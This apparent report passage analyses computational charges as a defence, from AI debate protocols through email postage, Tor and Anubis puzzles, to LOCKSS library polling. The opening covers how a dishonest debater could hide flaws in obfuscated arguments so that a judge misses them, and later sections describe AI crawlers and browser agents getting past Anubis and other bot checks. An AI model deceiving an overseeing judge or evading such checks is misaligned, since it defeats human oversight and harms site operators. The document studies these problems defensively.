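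Barnes objected that the 2025 version didn't solve the examples from the original work on obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that its stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition is more permissive but helps such proofs little. If all *q* subclaims are necessary, ρ equals *q*, and the training signal is about as weak as with random picking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

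The same problem appears without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which one AI system proves its answer to a judge. The judge can check just a sample of the human judgements if the answer would stay the same with a small fraction of them wrong, but generally has to check them all if the answer depends on every one being right.

In the 2025 discussion, Irving added the condition that Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. A developer can meet this condition in training by using copies of one model for both roles. The condition may fail in a debate open to outsiders, because an attacker may bring a better model than the honest side has.

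### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Both started as copies of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages that were often several thousand words long, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

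After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. After every fifth batch, they updated the prover with reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that it earns higher rewards.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage.

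Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and training. The theory identifies the best strategies, but gradually adjusting a language model doesn't necessarily lead to them. Poor subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy. This noise made it harder for the estimator to learn, so the prover got little useful feedback.

These results are a fair warning about the gap between a theorem and a training method, but they are weak evidence against the protocol. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute it. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and the main run lasted at most 100 batches, enough for only about 20 prover updates. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they never tested a model that could reliably produce sensible subclaims. Their debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment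 didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments. A more informative test would start with models that can already split claims coherently and estimate probabilities well, then train them against arguments with known hidden errors.

### Paying for redundancy

Changing the protocol addresses the cause of the attrition problem more directly than charging for length does, but it also excludes some long honest arguments. Doubly-efficient debate excludes those that are too long to write out, and prover-estimator debate excludes those that are too fragile. A charge per claim excludes arguments for their length, whether or not anyone could find a flaw in them.

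Such a charge could make honest play harder in either protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side would pay for every step that the rules require it to write. In prover-estimator debate, it would pay for the extra evidence that makes an argument stable. Suppose Alice can support each claim either with two subclaims that must both be true, or with three of which any two are enough. Over six rounds, she would state 12 claims with the first option and 18 with the second. The second option lowers ρ from 2 to 1.5, which reduces the number of debates needed for a useful training signal from about 64 to about 11. But it would cost 50% more under a charge per claim, which would give Alice a reason to choose the first, more fragile argument.

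## Computational postage for email

The idea of making senders spend computation on each message began with email, which looks like a much easier case than debate. Spammers must send huge numbers of messages to make any money, and recipients can usually recognise spam at a glance. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide. Spammers earned so little per message that even a very small charge might have exceeded their gain.

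### Stamps made of computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed deterring junk mail by making senders spend computing time on each message. They chose computing time over money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. The sender's computer evaluates a *pricing function* of the message, the recipient's address and the time, and attaches the result. The recipient's mail program checks the result and discards the message if the result is wrong or out of date.

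A pricing function must be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing it for a thousand messages must take about a thousand times as much work as for one. In Dwork and Naor's simplest example, the sender has to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. Finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications for a prime of the length they suggest, while checking it takes one.

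They intended some senders to do less computation than others. Some of their functions have a secret shortcut, which an authority could use to stamp bulk mail, such as conference announcements, for a fee. Each recipient could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no stamp.

Adam Back independently invented Hashcash, a simpler scheme that needs no authority and uses a trial-and-error puzzle like the one described earlier. Programmers call the scrambling function a hash function and its output a hash. Back (1997), in *hash cash postage implementation*, gave the example of a stamp for a service named "flame". His program hashed the date and the name, then tried adding different numbers to the end until the new hash began with the same 17 bits as the original. This takes 2^17 (about 131,000) tries on average, but the program found a match after 57,450, in about eight seconds.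 The recipient needed only two hashes to check the stamp, and Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, reduced this to one by requiring the hash to begin with zeros instead.

The number of matching bits determines how much computation a stamp takes. The default is 20 bits in the later tool described in Ubuntu's *hashcash* manual. A 20-bit stamp requires about a million tries, which would have taken Back's 1997 program nearly two and a half minutes. Each stamp includes the recipient's address and the date, and recipients keep a record of used stamps, so a spammer needs a new one for every recipient. Back predicted that a 20-bit requirement "would put spammers out of business overnight". Stamping a million emails would have taken his machine more than four and a half years.

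Microsoft, where Dwork was then working, later explored a similar scheme called Penny Black. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Wants Spammers to Pay a Price* reported that each email would take the sender's computer about ten seconds. Microsoft's researchers calculated that one machine could then send at most about 8,000 messages a day, so spammers would have to invest heavily in machines. In a reply on a cryptography mailing list, *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, Honig (2003) pointed out that spammers could hijack other people's machines instead.

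### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how much work would deter spam and how many honest senders it would block. Their revised version of September 2004 starts from estimates of about 72 billion emails a day, 65% of them spam. That left 25 billion legitimate emails from about 260 million computers, or roughly 100 each. Around 40% of legitimate email came from mailing lists, which could not practically compute a stamp for every subscriber. Laurie and Clayton exempted these, assuming that subscribers would accept list mail without a stamp. The average computer then had to make about 60 stamps a day.

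A spammer who bought 100 computers would spend about $1 a day to own and run each one, so to make a profit of $100 a day, each would have to bring in $2. Advertisers were paying about 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 40,000 a day. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per email would have made that impossible. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if proof of work made spam scarcer. Each machine would then need to send only 2,000 emails a day, and the puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds.

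At the higher price of 0.1 cents per email, each sale would cost an advertiser $33.33 if 0.003% of recipients bought something. Some advertisers were selling fake medicines for $59.95 that had cost them $2.50, so Laurie and Clayton considered this price realistic.

A spammer who hijacks computers doesn't pay for them, so a puzzle can only limit how much email each one sends. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, each could send no more than 250 emails a day, which required a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve. Both assumptions favoured proof of work. The MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, a rate equivalent to three million computers worldwide. The top row below shows their result, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to less favourable assumptions.

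| Hijacked computers | Spam allowed, as a share of legitimate email | Emails per computer per day | Computing time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 250 | 346 seconds |
| 3 million | 1% | 83 | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 25 | 58 minutes |

In the bottom row, the average honest computer could not send even half of its 60 daily emails.

The 346-second puzzle would already have blocked some honest senders, because some people send far more email than others. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of the British provider and found that 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, while a few sent many times more.

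| Puzzle | Daily limit for honest senders | Share of senders over the daily limit | Share over the equivalent hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.2 seconds | about 500 | 0.62% | 5% |
| 346 seconds | about 250 | 1.56% | 13% |

The limit in the top row is 500 rather than 2,000 because spammers would buy fast machines, while honest senders would use whatever they owned. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a new desktop computer could take an hour on a handheld one. Laurie and Clayton allowed for only a fourfold difference in speed, the smallest that designers of memory-bound puzzles had achieved. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on their computers just before sending email, while a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night. The revised paper gives the two hourly percentages in the opposite order, but the original pairs 13% with the stricter limit.

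In the original version, from May 2004, Laurie and Clayton found that only 0.13% of senders would exceed the daily limit of 1,750 emails if spammers bought their own machines. That limit made no allowance for slower computers. In the revision, they thank Ted Wobber, one of the Penny Black researchers, for spotting "an arithmetic howler", but don't say what it was. It was probably the profit an advertiser would need per sale at 0.1 cents per email, which the May version put at $4.35, although its own inputs give about $43. The correction made a return to 0.1 cents less plausible but didn't affect the calculation for hijacked computers.

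Later evidence suggests that the 43-second figure was much too high. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measured how often spam led to a sale. According to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008), almost 350 million messages produced 28 sales, a response rate several hundred times lower than the 0.003% that Laurie and Clayton had used. Rao and Reiley's figure of $200 million a year also implies low earnings, about 0.0005 cents per message if there were roughly 100 billion spam emails a day, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports. At that rate, a quarter-second puzzle would make spamming unprofitable for someone whose machines had to earn $2 a day. The puzzle would need to be somewhat longer in practice, because filters were removing most spam before anyone saw it, and without them each message would earn more.

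Hijacked computers undermine this more hopeful estimate. With a ten-second puzzle and the same revenue per message, each hijacked computer would earn an attacker less than five cents a day, but a million of them would bring in about $47,000 a day. A charge per seat in a group debate has the same weakness when attackers take over agents that other people have paid for.

The monetary cost to honest senders was smaller than the share of blocked senders suggests. A business could buy an extra computer for about $1 a day and make 250 of the hardest stamps daily, at 0.4 cents each. Mailing lists would have had more trouble without their exemption. Stamping one issue of a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would take one computer 40 days and cost about $40, which is a lot for a list run by volunteers. But making stamps harder could not fix the basic problem that spammers could steal the computation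 honest senders had to buy.

### A price that depends on reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted the figures from the May version but dropped the assumption that everyone solves the same puzzle. In their scheme, a new sender starts with puzzles that take 350 seconds per email. After 14 emails with no detected spam, the time drops to ten seconds. If a filter later flags an email as spam, the sender's next 14 emails require 350 seconds each. Liu and Camp assumed that the filter would catch 99% of spam and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate email, roughly what commercial vendors claimed.

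In their simulations, spammers paid an average of about 349 seconds per email and honest senders about 52. With a 1% false alarm rate, an honest sender gets through 99 emails on average at the low price before paying the high price for 14. The average is therefore

(99 × 10 + 14 × 350) / 113 ≈ 52 seconds.

Most of this computing time comes from false alarms. Without them, an established honest sender would spend only ten seconds. Spammers rarely qualify for the short computation because the filter usually catches the first spam they send after a penalty ends.

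The average of 52 seconds for honest senders is slightly above Liu and Camp's target of at most 50. After further simulations, they recommend shortening the penalty to ten emails, which reduces the honest average to about 42 seconds, while spammers still spend almost 350.

These averages appear to leave out the extra computing required of new senders. Liu and Camp averaged over 100 emails, and a newcomer who had to compute for 350 seconds for each of the first 14 and ten seconds for each of the rest would average 58 seconds, even with no false alarms. The first 14 emails alone would take 82 minutes. Liu and Camp defend the high initial requirement with industry data in which about 30% of email came from previously unseen network addresses, and more than 95% of that email was malicious. The requirement also stops spammers from escaping a bad record by changing addresses.

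### What the puzzle adds to the filter

A filter that catches 99% of spam could delete what it catches. The May version of Laurie and Clayton's paper estimated that there were 32 billion spam emails a day, so 320 million would get past such a filter. That equals 1.3% of legitimate email, close to the 1% that their 346-second puzzle was meant to achieve. At the error rates Liu and Camp assumed, the filter alone would therefore have reduced spam almost to the target level, at least until spammers responded by sending more.

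The puzzle helps much more when the filter is worse. Liu and Camp considered a 20-second puzzle that rises to 370 seconds for the ten emails after a detection. They found that spammers still spent an average of 348 seconds per email when the filter caught only 60% of spam, because the longer puzzle also applies to emails the filter misses. With the filter alone, 12.8 billion spam emails would get through each day, about half the volume of legitimate email. With the puzzle as well, a million hijacked computers could send only about 250 million a day, and the 100 million that got through would equal 0.4% of the volume of legitimate email.

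False alarms have to stay rare, however, because the penalty also multiplies their effect. On mathematics problems, MiniRep's detector caught 34.75% of planted answers and flagged 9.42% of the others. At those rates, Liu and Camp's original computation requirements and 14-message penalty would take attackers about 310 seconds per message and honest participants about 212. Attackers would do only about one and a half times as much computation as honest participants, compared with almost seven times as much in the email simulation.

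The scheme therefore relies on the filter and the sender's record to determine who is penalized, and on the puzzle to make the penalty burdensome. Liu and Camp acknowledge that the work required of established senders could be zero, which would put them on a whitelist and leave only newcomers and suspected spammers doing any work. This is close to Dwork and Naor's list of frequent correspondents. It would help mailing lists, which would otherwise need six days of computing to send 10,000 emails at 52 seconds each. It doesn't solve the problem of unequal hardware, which Liu and Camp leave out of their model, and a newcomer with an old phone might never finish the first 14 puzzles.

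### Optional stamps

All these calculations assume that everyone adopts the system at once. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) describes the two-price scheme as price discrimination and suggests that low adoption may explain why proof of work had not yet been effective. Liu concludes only that it "could work".

In practice, stamps were optional. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin could count a valid Hashcash stamp in a message's favour, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::Hashcash*. Microsoft had a similar feature called a postmark, which was meant to keep legitimate mail out of the junk folder. An optional stamp may help an honest sender get past a filter, but it doesn't make spam harder to send, because spammers can leave it out. Recipients couldn't safely reject unstamped mail because most honest senders didn't use stamps, and senders had little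 reason to use them because so few recipients checked for them.

In *Remove HashCash support from trunk*, SpamAssassin developer Krohns (2019) proposed removing Hashcash support and wrote, "I don't think anyone used this even 15 years ago." The other developers who commented agreed, and Apache SpamAssassin's *UPGRADE* notes list its complete removal in version 4.0, released in December 2022. Email never tried compulsory computational postage on a large scale, so the case against it relies on calculations like Laurie and Clayton's. People have since put Hashcash's puzzle to other uses. Anubis, for example, copies it to protect websites from automated visitors.

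## Computational puzzles on the web: Tor and Anubis

Computational postage eventually got a large-scale trial, but on websites rather than in email. Since 2023, the anonymity network Tor has let sites rank visitors by how much computation they have done. Anubis, a free program that many libraries and software projects adopted in 2025, makes visitors' browsers solve a puzzle before they see a page. The computation needed on Tor is zero until a site is overloaded and then rises with demand, while Anubis normally requires the same small amount from each new visitor.

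### An auction for places in the queue

Tor hides people's locations by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. An *onion service* is a website or other service that hides its own location in the same way. To reach one, a visitor's software sends a short request, and the service builds a new connection across the network, which takes much more work. Attackers exploit this difference by flooding services with requests. An ordinary website can limit requests from each address, but an onion service can't see its visitors' addresses. It can't use a CAPTCHA either, because it could only show one after building the connection.

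The Tor Project, which maintains the software, released a puzzle defence in August 2023. The Tor Project's *Common protocol* specifies how it works:

1. The service publishes a random number for use in the puzzle and a suggested *effort*, which is roughly the number of solutions a visitor should expect to try before finding one that qualifies.
2. The visitor's software solves the puzzle and attaches the result to its request. It can put in more or less effort than the service suggests. A request with no solution has an effort of zero.
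3. The service checks the solution, which is quick, and adds the request to a queue.
4. The service handles the requests with the highest effort first, by default at up to 250 per second. If the queue gets too long, it discards the half with the lowest effort.

The suggested effort starts at zero. Every five minutes, the service reviews it and raises it if requests that offered enough effort are still waiting or had to be discarded. The new value is the larger of the old value plus one and the total effort of all queued requests divided by the number of requests handled. For example, if the service handled 75,000 requests in five minutes and the queued requests had a total effort of six million, the new value would be 80. When the queue is nearly empty, the service cuts the suggested effort by a third. A suggested effort of 10,000 would therefore take almost two hours to fall below one.

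Visitors can also raise their own effort. After a failed attempt, the visitor's software should double its effort, or increase it by half once it has reached 1,000, up to a maximum of 10,000. In practice this helps little, because a visitor may wait 90 seconds to find out that a request has failed and, according to the specification, Tor's main program doesn't retry reliably. Most visitors therefore use the effort the service suggests.

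An auction makes flooding expensive because an attacker has to outbid honest visitors for every place, while each visitor needs only one. The same would apply in the earlier example, where the judge could read only 40 of 401 contributions, if the judge read the 40 with the most effort behind them instead of a random sample. If the honest author had spent five cents, the attacker would have to spend more than five cents on each of 40 contributions to keep the honest author out, or more than $2 in total. That is over 40 times what the honest author spent, but still very little for a verdict worth $3,000.

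The queue measures only effort, so it handles a surge of readers from a popular news story the same way as an attack. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* says that a crowd of genuine readers could drive up the required effort until many of them failed to connect. Some would then give up, and the required effort would fall again.

### Tor services under attack

Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) tested the defence on the live network in *Onions Got Puzzled*. They flooded their own onion service for 24 hours using 30 processor cores, which would cost about $1.44 an hour to rent at the prices they quote. Without puzzles, honest visitors mostly waited more than 90 seconds, when Tor's browser gives up. With puzzles, they waited only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so. The attack peaked at 505 requests per second but averaged only 47, because the increasing difficulty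 of the puzzles slowed it down.

This is good evidence that puzzles can stop an attack that uses few resources, but Lee and colleagues measured these waiting times only on a desktop computer. The Tor Project's FAQ gives the speeds of three devices and, based on those speeds, estimates of how long each would need for the maximum effort of 10,000.

| Device | Solutions per second | Time for maximum effort | Time without the fast version of the puzzle software |
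|---|---|---|---|
| Fast desktop | 250 | 40 seconds | 13.2 minutes |
| Older computer | 180 | 55 seconds | 24.8 minutes |
| Phone from 2018 | 87 | 115 seconds | 25.6 minutes |

The designers chose a puzzle that gives specialised hardware little advantage, and the desktop is only about three times as fast as the phone, a slightly smaller gap than the fourfold difference Laurie and Clayton assumed for email. But the phone would still usually miss the 90-second deadline at the maximum difficulty, and devices with older kinds of processor can't run the fast version. The Tor Project accepts that slow devices may be shut out during an attack. It expects attacks to become rare once they stop working, but says this is hard to check because nobody can count deterred attacks.

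A well-funded attacker could still shut everyone out. Lee and colleagues estimate that filling all 250 places per second at the maximum effort would cost $478.90 an hour, or about $11,500 a day. This would deter a casual attacker but perhaps not a government trying to silence a whistle-blowing site. SecureDrop, which whistle-blowers use to contact journalists, has turned on the puzzles by default in new installations since version 2.9.0, according to its *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface*.

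Hijacked computers would make the attack cheaper. The Tor Project's *Analysis and discussion* includes a table based on the rule that, to limit an attacker with *N* computers to *r* successful requests per second, each puzzle must take *N*/*r* seconds on a similar computer. For 500 computers and five requests per second, that is 100 seconds. By the same rule, about 10,000 fast desktops could fill all 250 places at the maximum effort. Against the million hijacked computers in Laurie and Clayton's email calculation, each puzzle would have to take more than an hour.

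The Tor Project replies that using hijacked computers to solve puzzles still has drawbacks for attackers. They could use the computers to mine cryptocurrency instead, and the owners may notice a noisy fan or a flat battery and remove the malicious software. This also weakens the argument that hijacked machines would have defeated computational postage for email, though how much is unclear. The Tor Project claims to protect only against small and medium-sized attacks.

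### Raising the price for everyone else

An attacker can also make the puzzles too hard for honest visitors while leaving the queue mostly empty. Lee and colleagues found that the rule for setting puzzle difficulty raised it too much after short bursts of requests. They raised the suggested effort on their own service from zero to 27,636 for about $1.20 and could then keep it high for about ten cents an hour. Visitors' software caps its effort at 10,000. Even so, the average wait on a fast desktop rose above 30 seconds, and about a tenth of attempts timed out. On two phones, the average wait exceeded the 90-second limit.

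The defence itself made this attack cheap. If a site had 1,000 visitors an hour and each spent 40 seconds solving a puzzle at the raised difficulty, their computing would cost about 53 cents an hour at the same rental prices, compared with ten cents for the attacker. The cost ratio is therefore about 0.2, excluding the visitors' time and the value of the connections that fail.

Lee and colleagues argue that no rule for setting puzzle difficulty can fully prevent both inflation of the difficulty and flooding. If a short burst of requests raises the difficulty sharply, attackers can inflate it cheaply. If only a sustained flood raises it, attackers can flood the service for much of each five-minute period at the old difficulty. The proof defines resistance to the two attacks so that the scores always add up to the same total, which makes the trade-off partly a matter of definition. A compromise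 can still work well. Their rule raises the difficulty in proportion to how long the flood lasts. They estimate that inflating the difficulty would then cost $383.10 an hour, 80% of the cost of flooding the queue at maximum effort. In a test with an ordinary flood, honest visitors waited only slightly longer than under the old rule.

The Tor Project has a similar proposal of its own, which it lists as open. *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposes a rule under which a request has the same effect on the suggested effort whenever it arrives. The suggested effort would also fall in proportion to the service's spare capacity, and the service would treat any effort above 10,000 as 10,000, so that attackers couldn't gain priority over visitors whose software stops at that level. A debate that raised its entry fee whenever contributions surged would need similar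 safeguards, or an attacker could pay for one brief surge and leave honest participants facing the higher fee.

### What a week's access costs a crawler

Anubis is meant to keep out crawlers, the programs that AI companies and others use to copy web pages in bulk. By default, its Hashcash-style puzzle requires the visitor's browser to find a hash that starts with four hexadecimal zeros (16 zero bits), which takes 2^16 (65,536) tries on average. The browser then receives a token that gives it access for seven days.

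Tavis Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), calculated how much this would cost a crawler that wanted access to every protected site. He used the software's 11,508 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub as a rough count of the sites. A small virtual machine that Google offers for free could compute about 2^21 (two million) hashes per second, so the total time was

11,508 × 2^16 / 2^21 ≈ 360 seconds.

Six minutes of free computing would therefore be enough to get a week's access to all of them. Ormandy concluded that the work was negligible for an AI company with a data centre but noticeable for people with little computing power.

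One objection is that a crawler can't do much with a single token per site. Symbiote, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that sites can easily block or rate-limit a crawler that uses only a few addresses, which is why crawlers spread their requests over so many. If a site accepts each token from only one address, a crawler with 500,000 addresses needs 500,000 tokens. The calculation for one site becomes

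500,000 × 2^16 / 2^21 = 15,625 seconds,

or about 4.3 hours. At 9.6 cents an hour, the rental price that Lee and colleagues used for a small machine, this would cost 42 cents a week. Doing the same on all 11,508 sites would cost about $4,800 a week. The objection therefore makes a big difference to Ormandy's total, but the price of any one site remains trivial.

Site operators can make the puzzle harder, but this slows honest visitors too. Zakaria, in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026), estimates that a script in a browser tries about half a million hashes per second. The table uses that rate for honest visitors and the rate of Ormandy's free machine for the crawler.

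| Zeros required | Honest visitor's computing time | Crawler's computing time for 500,000 tokens | Crawler's weekly cost for one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 seconds | 4.3 hours | $0.42 |
| 5 | 2 seconds | 69 hours | $6.65 |
| 6 | 34 seconds | 1,100 hours | $106 |
| 7 | 9 minutes | 17,800 hours | $1,700 |

A puzzle hard enough that it might deter a crawler's operator would drive away almost every human visitor. Even these figures make Anubis look more effective than it is, because Zakaria estimates that a purpose-built program can try about 50 million hashes per second on ordinary hardware, a hundred times as many as the browser script. Tor's puzzle was designed to narrow such differences, but Anubis's default puzzle gives a large advantage to anyone who doesn't use a browser.

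Crawlers also tend to get more pages for each token. In one week in late 2024, the library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received about 3.6 million requests from 207,351 addresses, or about 17 per address. The library didn't use Anubis, but if each address had needed a token, the free machine could have produced all the tokens in under two hours. A person who read five pages that week would have done more than three times as much computation per page as the crawler.

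### The price or the browser

Despite these figures, several operators saw a large improvement when they installed Anubis. Duke University Libraries began rolling it out in June 2025. People normally sent its book catalogue about one request per second, but the catalogue received more than 40 per second when crawlers overwhelmed it. The library's websites responded much faster afterwards. According to Slashdot, a system administrator at the software project GNOME reported that only about 3.2% of requests to its code-hosting site had got past Anubis.

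Anubis probably blocked the bots by requiring visitors to run JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages, rather than by making them work on a puzzle. Duke describes running JavaScript as "something bots tend not to be able to do". Simple crawlers download a page's text without running its scripts, so they would fail even if the puzzle took no work. GNOME's figure fits this explanation, because the requests kept arriving and failing. A crawler's operator who found that the puzzle took too much computation would presumably have stopped sending them.

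The University of North Carolina's experience also shows how much a site can achieve without relying on price. Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI*, describe a series of defences there:

- Rate limits on each address brought only brief relief, because the crawlers returned with slightly slower streams of requests from a huge pool of addresses.
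- Blocking addresses that combined implausibly many search filters cut weekly requests by 81%. Within about a month, the crawlers were using fewer filters and more addresses.
- A commercial firewall worked for nearly a month before large numbers of crawlers got through.
- Turnstile, a free service from the internet company Cloudflare, returned the servers to normal load within hours. A few outages followed, which ended when the library restored its block on searches with too many filters.

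Turnstile examines a visitor's browser and behaviour and includes a small computational puzzle. Its success is therefore evidence for checking browsers, but gives little evidence about whether the puzzle helped. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025), an earlier account from the university, credited an AI-based firewall with weakening the attack. The library had moved to Turnstile by the time Casden and colleagues published their account.

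Crawlers later adapted to Anubis too. Codeberg, a non-profit code-hosting site in Berlin, had found Anubis effective, but in August 2025 it reported that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles and were badly slowing the site. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* adds that some of the crawlers came from networks run by the Chinese technology company Huawei. At kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, the administrator Ryabitsev-Prime reported that crawlers were solving puzzles with five zeros, which take 16 times as much work as the default. Anubis and some extra filtering removed about 45% of requests, but about seven million a day remained.

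The kernel.org report provides the clearest evidence on whether the amount of computation itself deters crawlers. Once crawlers could run the puzzle, even a sixteenfold increase in the work required didn't keep them away. This isn't conclusive, because some crawler operators may have given up unnoticed. A site operator could test the effect by giving half of new visitors the normal puzzle and the other half a script that required almost no computation. If both halves lost the same share of crawler traffic, the extra computation would have contributed nothing. None of these site operators reported such a comparison.

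Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, had held off from installing something like Anubis because he thought that crawlers' developers would just add code to solve the puzzles. In November 2025, Brucker, who was running Anubis "with quite some success", predicted that developers would do this once enough websites used it. This suggests that Anubis succeeded early on partly because few sites used it. Developers have to write the code to solve a puzzle only once, which isn't worth the effort for a few small sites but soon becomes worthwhile as more sites adopt the same defence.

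AI agents that operate a real browser pass the script test from the start. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six such agents to test sites with defences including Anubis, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some of the agents got past every defence, but Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six from human visitors by combining details of their network connections and browsers.

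Every participant in an AI debate can already run code, so requiring a script would exclude almost nobody. A puzzle like Anubis's would have to deter attackers solely through the computation it requires. Distinguishing humans from AI agents wouldn't help either, since the honest participants are AI agents too. Some developers have designed puzzles specifically for AI agents, but these raise different questions.

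### Who paid

Anubis was most likely to shut out visitors with unusual software. Ormandy lost access to the Linux mailing-list archive because he wasn't using a desktop browser. Zakaria says that Anubis excludes text-only browsers, feed readers and screen readers, although many blind people use screen readers with ordinary browsers that can run scripts. Duke warns that people are more likely to be blocked if they use an older browser, have turned off scripts or cookies, or are outside the university's network. Those who can't fix the problem themselves can fill in a form, and staff usually reply within five business days.

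The puzzles delayed people with slow devices. Fudzilla suggested that opening a page on GNOME's site could take a phone user around two minutes. For most people, the delay was much shorter. Zakaria estimates that it feels like one to five seconds at the default difficulty, most of it spent loading pages rather than computing. If people around the world solved ten million puzzles a day and lost two seconds on each, they would lose about 230 years of time each year. The number of puzzles is a guess, but the estimate shows how a short delay for each visitor can add up to a lot of lost time for honest users as a group.

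Tor's defence disadvantages people with old software less than Anubis does. The puzzle runs inside the Tor program, so visitors don't need to allow scripts on web pages. Someone whose version of Tor can't solve puzzles goes to the back of the queue, so they lose access only when an attack or a rush of visitors leaves the service without room for everyone. With Anubis, a browser that fails the test may be turned away even when the website is idle.

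UNC reduced the burden by applying Turnstile only to searches that used filters, checking each visitor at most once a day and exempting everyone on the campus network. In the first four months, the library learned of only two incidents of disruption to legitimate users, although some people who couldn't get in may have left without complaining.

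## Opinion polls among library archives: the LOCKSS system

Tor and Anubis charge website visitors. In LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a network that libraries use to preserve electronic journals, every participant both requests work from others and does work for them. Its designers combined computational charges with rate limits and records of past behaviour, then simulated an attacker with unlimited computing power. Their results help to separate the effects of the charges from those of the limits.

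### How libraries check their copies

Libraries own the paper journals they buy, but usually only rent access to online journals. LOCKSS lets each library keep its own copy on a cheap computer, called a *peer*. Disks decay and people make mistakes, so a copy can be damaged without anyone noticing. By the time the damage is discovered, the publisher may have disappeared, and any stored fingerprint of the original may have decayed too. The peers therefore compare their copies with each other.

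Giuli and colleagues describe these checks as opinion polls. About every three months, each peer holds a poll on each volume in its collection, a volume being a year's run of one journal:

1. The peer picks about 20 others at random from those it knows and sends each a fresh random number.
2. Each voter hashes the random number together with its own copy, block by block, and returns the results as its vote. Because the number is new, the voter has to process the whole copy again and can't reuse an old answer.
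3. The peer computes the same hashes from its own copy and compares them with the votes. It needs at least ten votes.
4. If nearly all the voters agree with the peer, it keeps its copy. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a repair from one of them. Anything in between sets off an alarm for a human operator.

LOCKSS polling resembles oversight by a group of AI agents. No peer can tell on its own whether its copy is right, votes take effort to produce and check, and some voters may be hostile. LOCKSS has the easier task, because honest peers with intact copies always give the same answer, while honest models often disagree. A close vote therefore signals trouble, and an attacker needs a landslide to corrupt a copy unnoticed. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues (2003) simulated an attacker who controlled 30% of 1,000 peers and had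 unlimited computing power. At worst, two years of attack raised a reader's chance of finding a damaged copy from 30% to 34%.

### Fifty machines against a thousand

The 2003 design was much weaker against attrition, even though it already required peers to solve puzzles to hold polls. For a volume that took two minutes to hash, the peer holding the poll had to spend 800 seconds on puzzles for each voter it invited, or about four and a half hours for 20 voters. Each voter then spent 200 seconds checking the puzzle and 600 producing its vote. An attacker who held useless polls therefore had to do as much work as its victims. Yet in Maniatis and colleagues' simulation, about 50 machines could stop 1,000 peers from collecting the votes they needed. The peers would have raised an alarm after about nine months, which the designers considered soon enough to prevent lasting damage.

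Requiring equal effort failed partly because honest peers had to find ten voters who were free at the same time, while the attacker could tie up victims one at a time. If a peer invites 20 others, each independently busy 40% of the time, the chance that at least ten are free is 87%. If the attacker raises the busy share to 60%, that chance falls to 24%.

Giuli and colleagues redesigned the system so that a peer collects votes one at a time over the full three months and retries any voter that was busy later. They also added defences that limit how much work an unknown peer can request.

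### Limiting requests

Under the basic *rate limit*, peers hold polls at a fixed pace, whatever others do. If peers polled more often after a failure, an attacker could make them overload one another. If they slowed down under pressure, the attacker would have achieved its aim. Tor's puzzle defence does respond to demand, which is a weakness because a short burst of requests could raise the difficulty for everyone. The fixed pace does mean that a peer may need several polling rounds to recover from a major disk failure. Peers also ignore votes they didn't ask for, refuse work that doesn't fit their schedule, and consider others' requests only about as often as they send their own.

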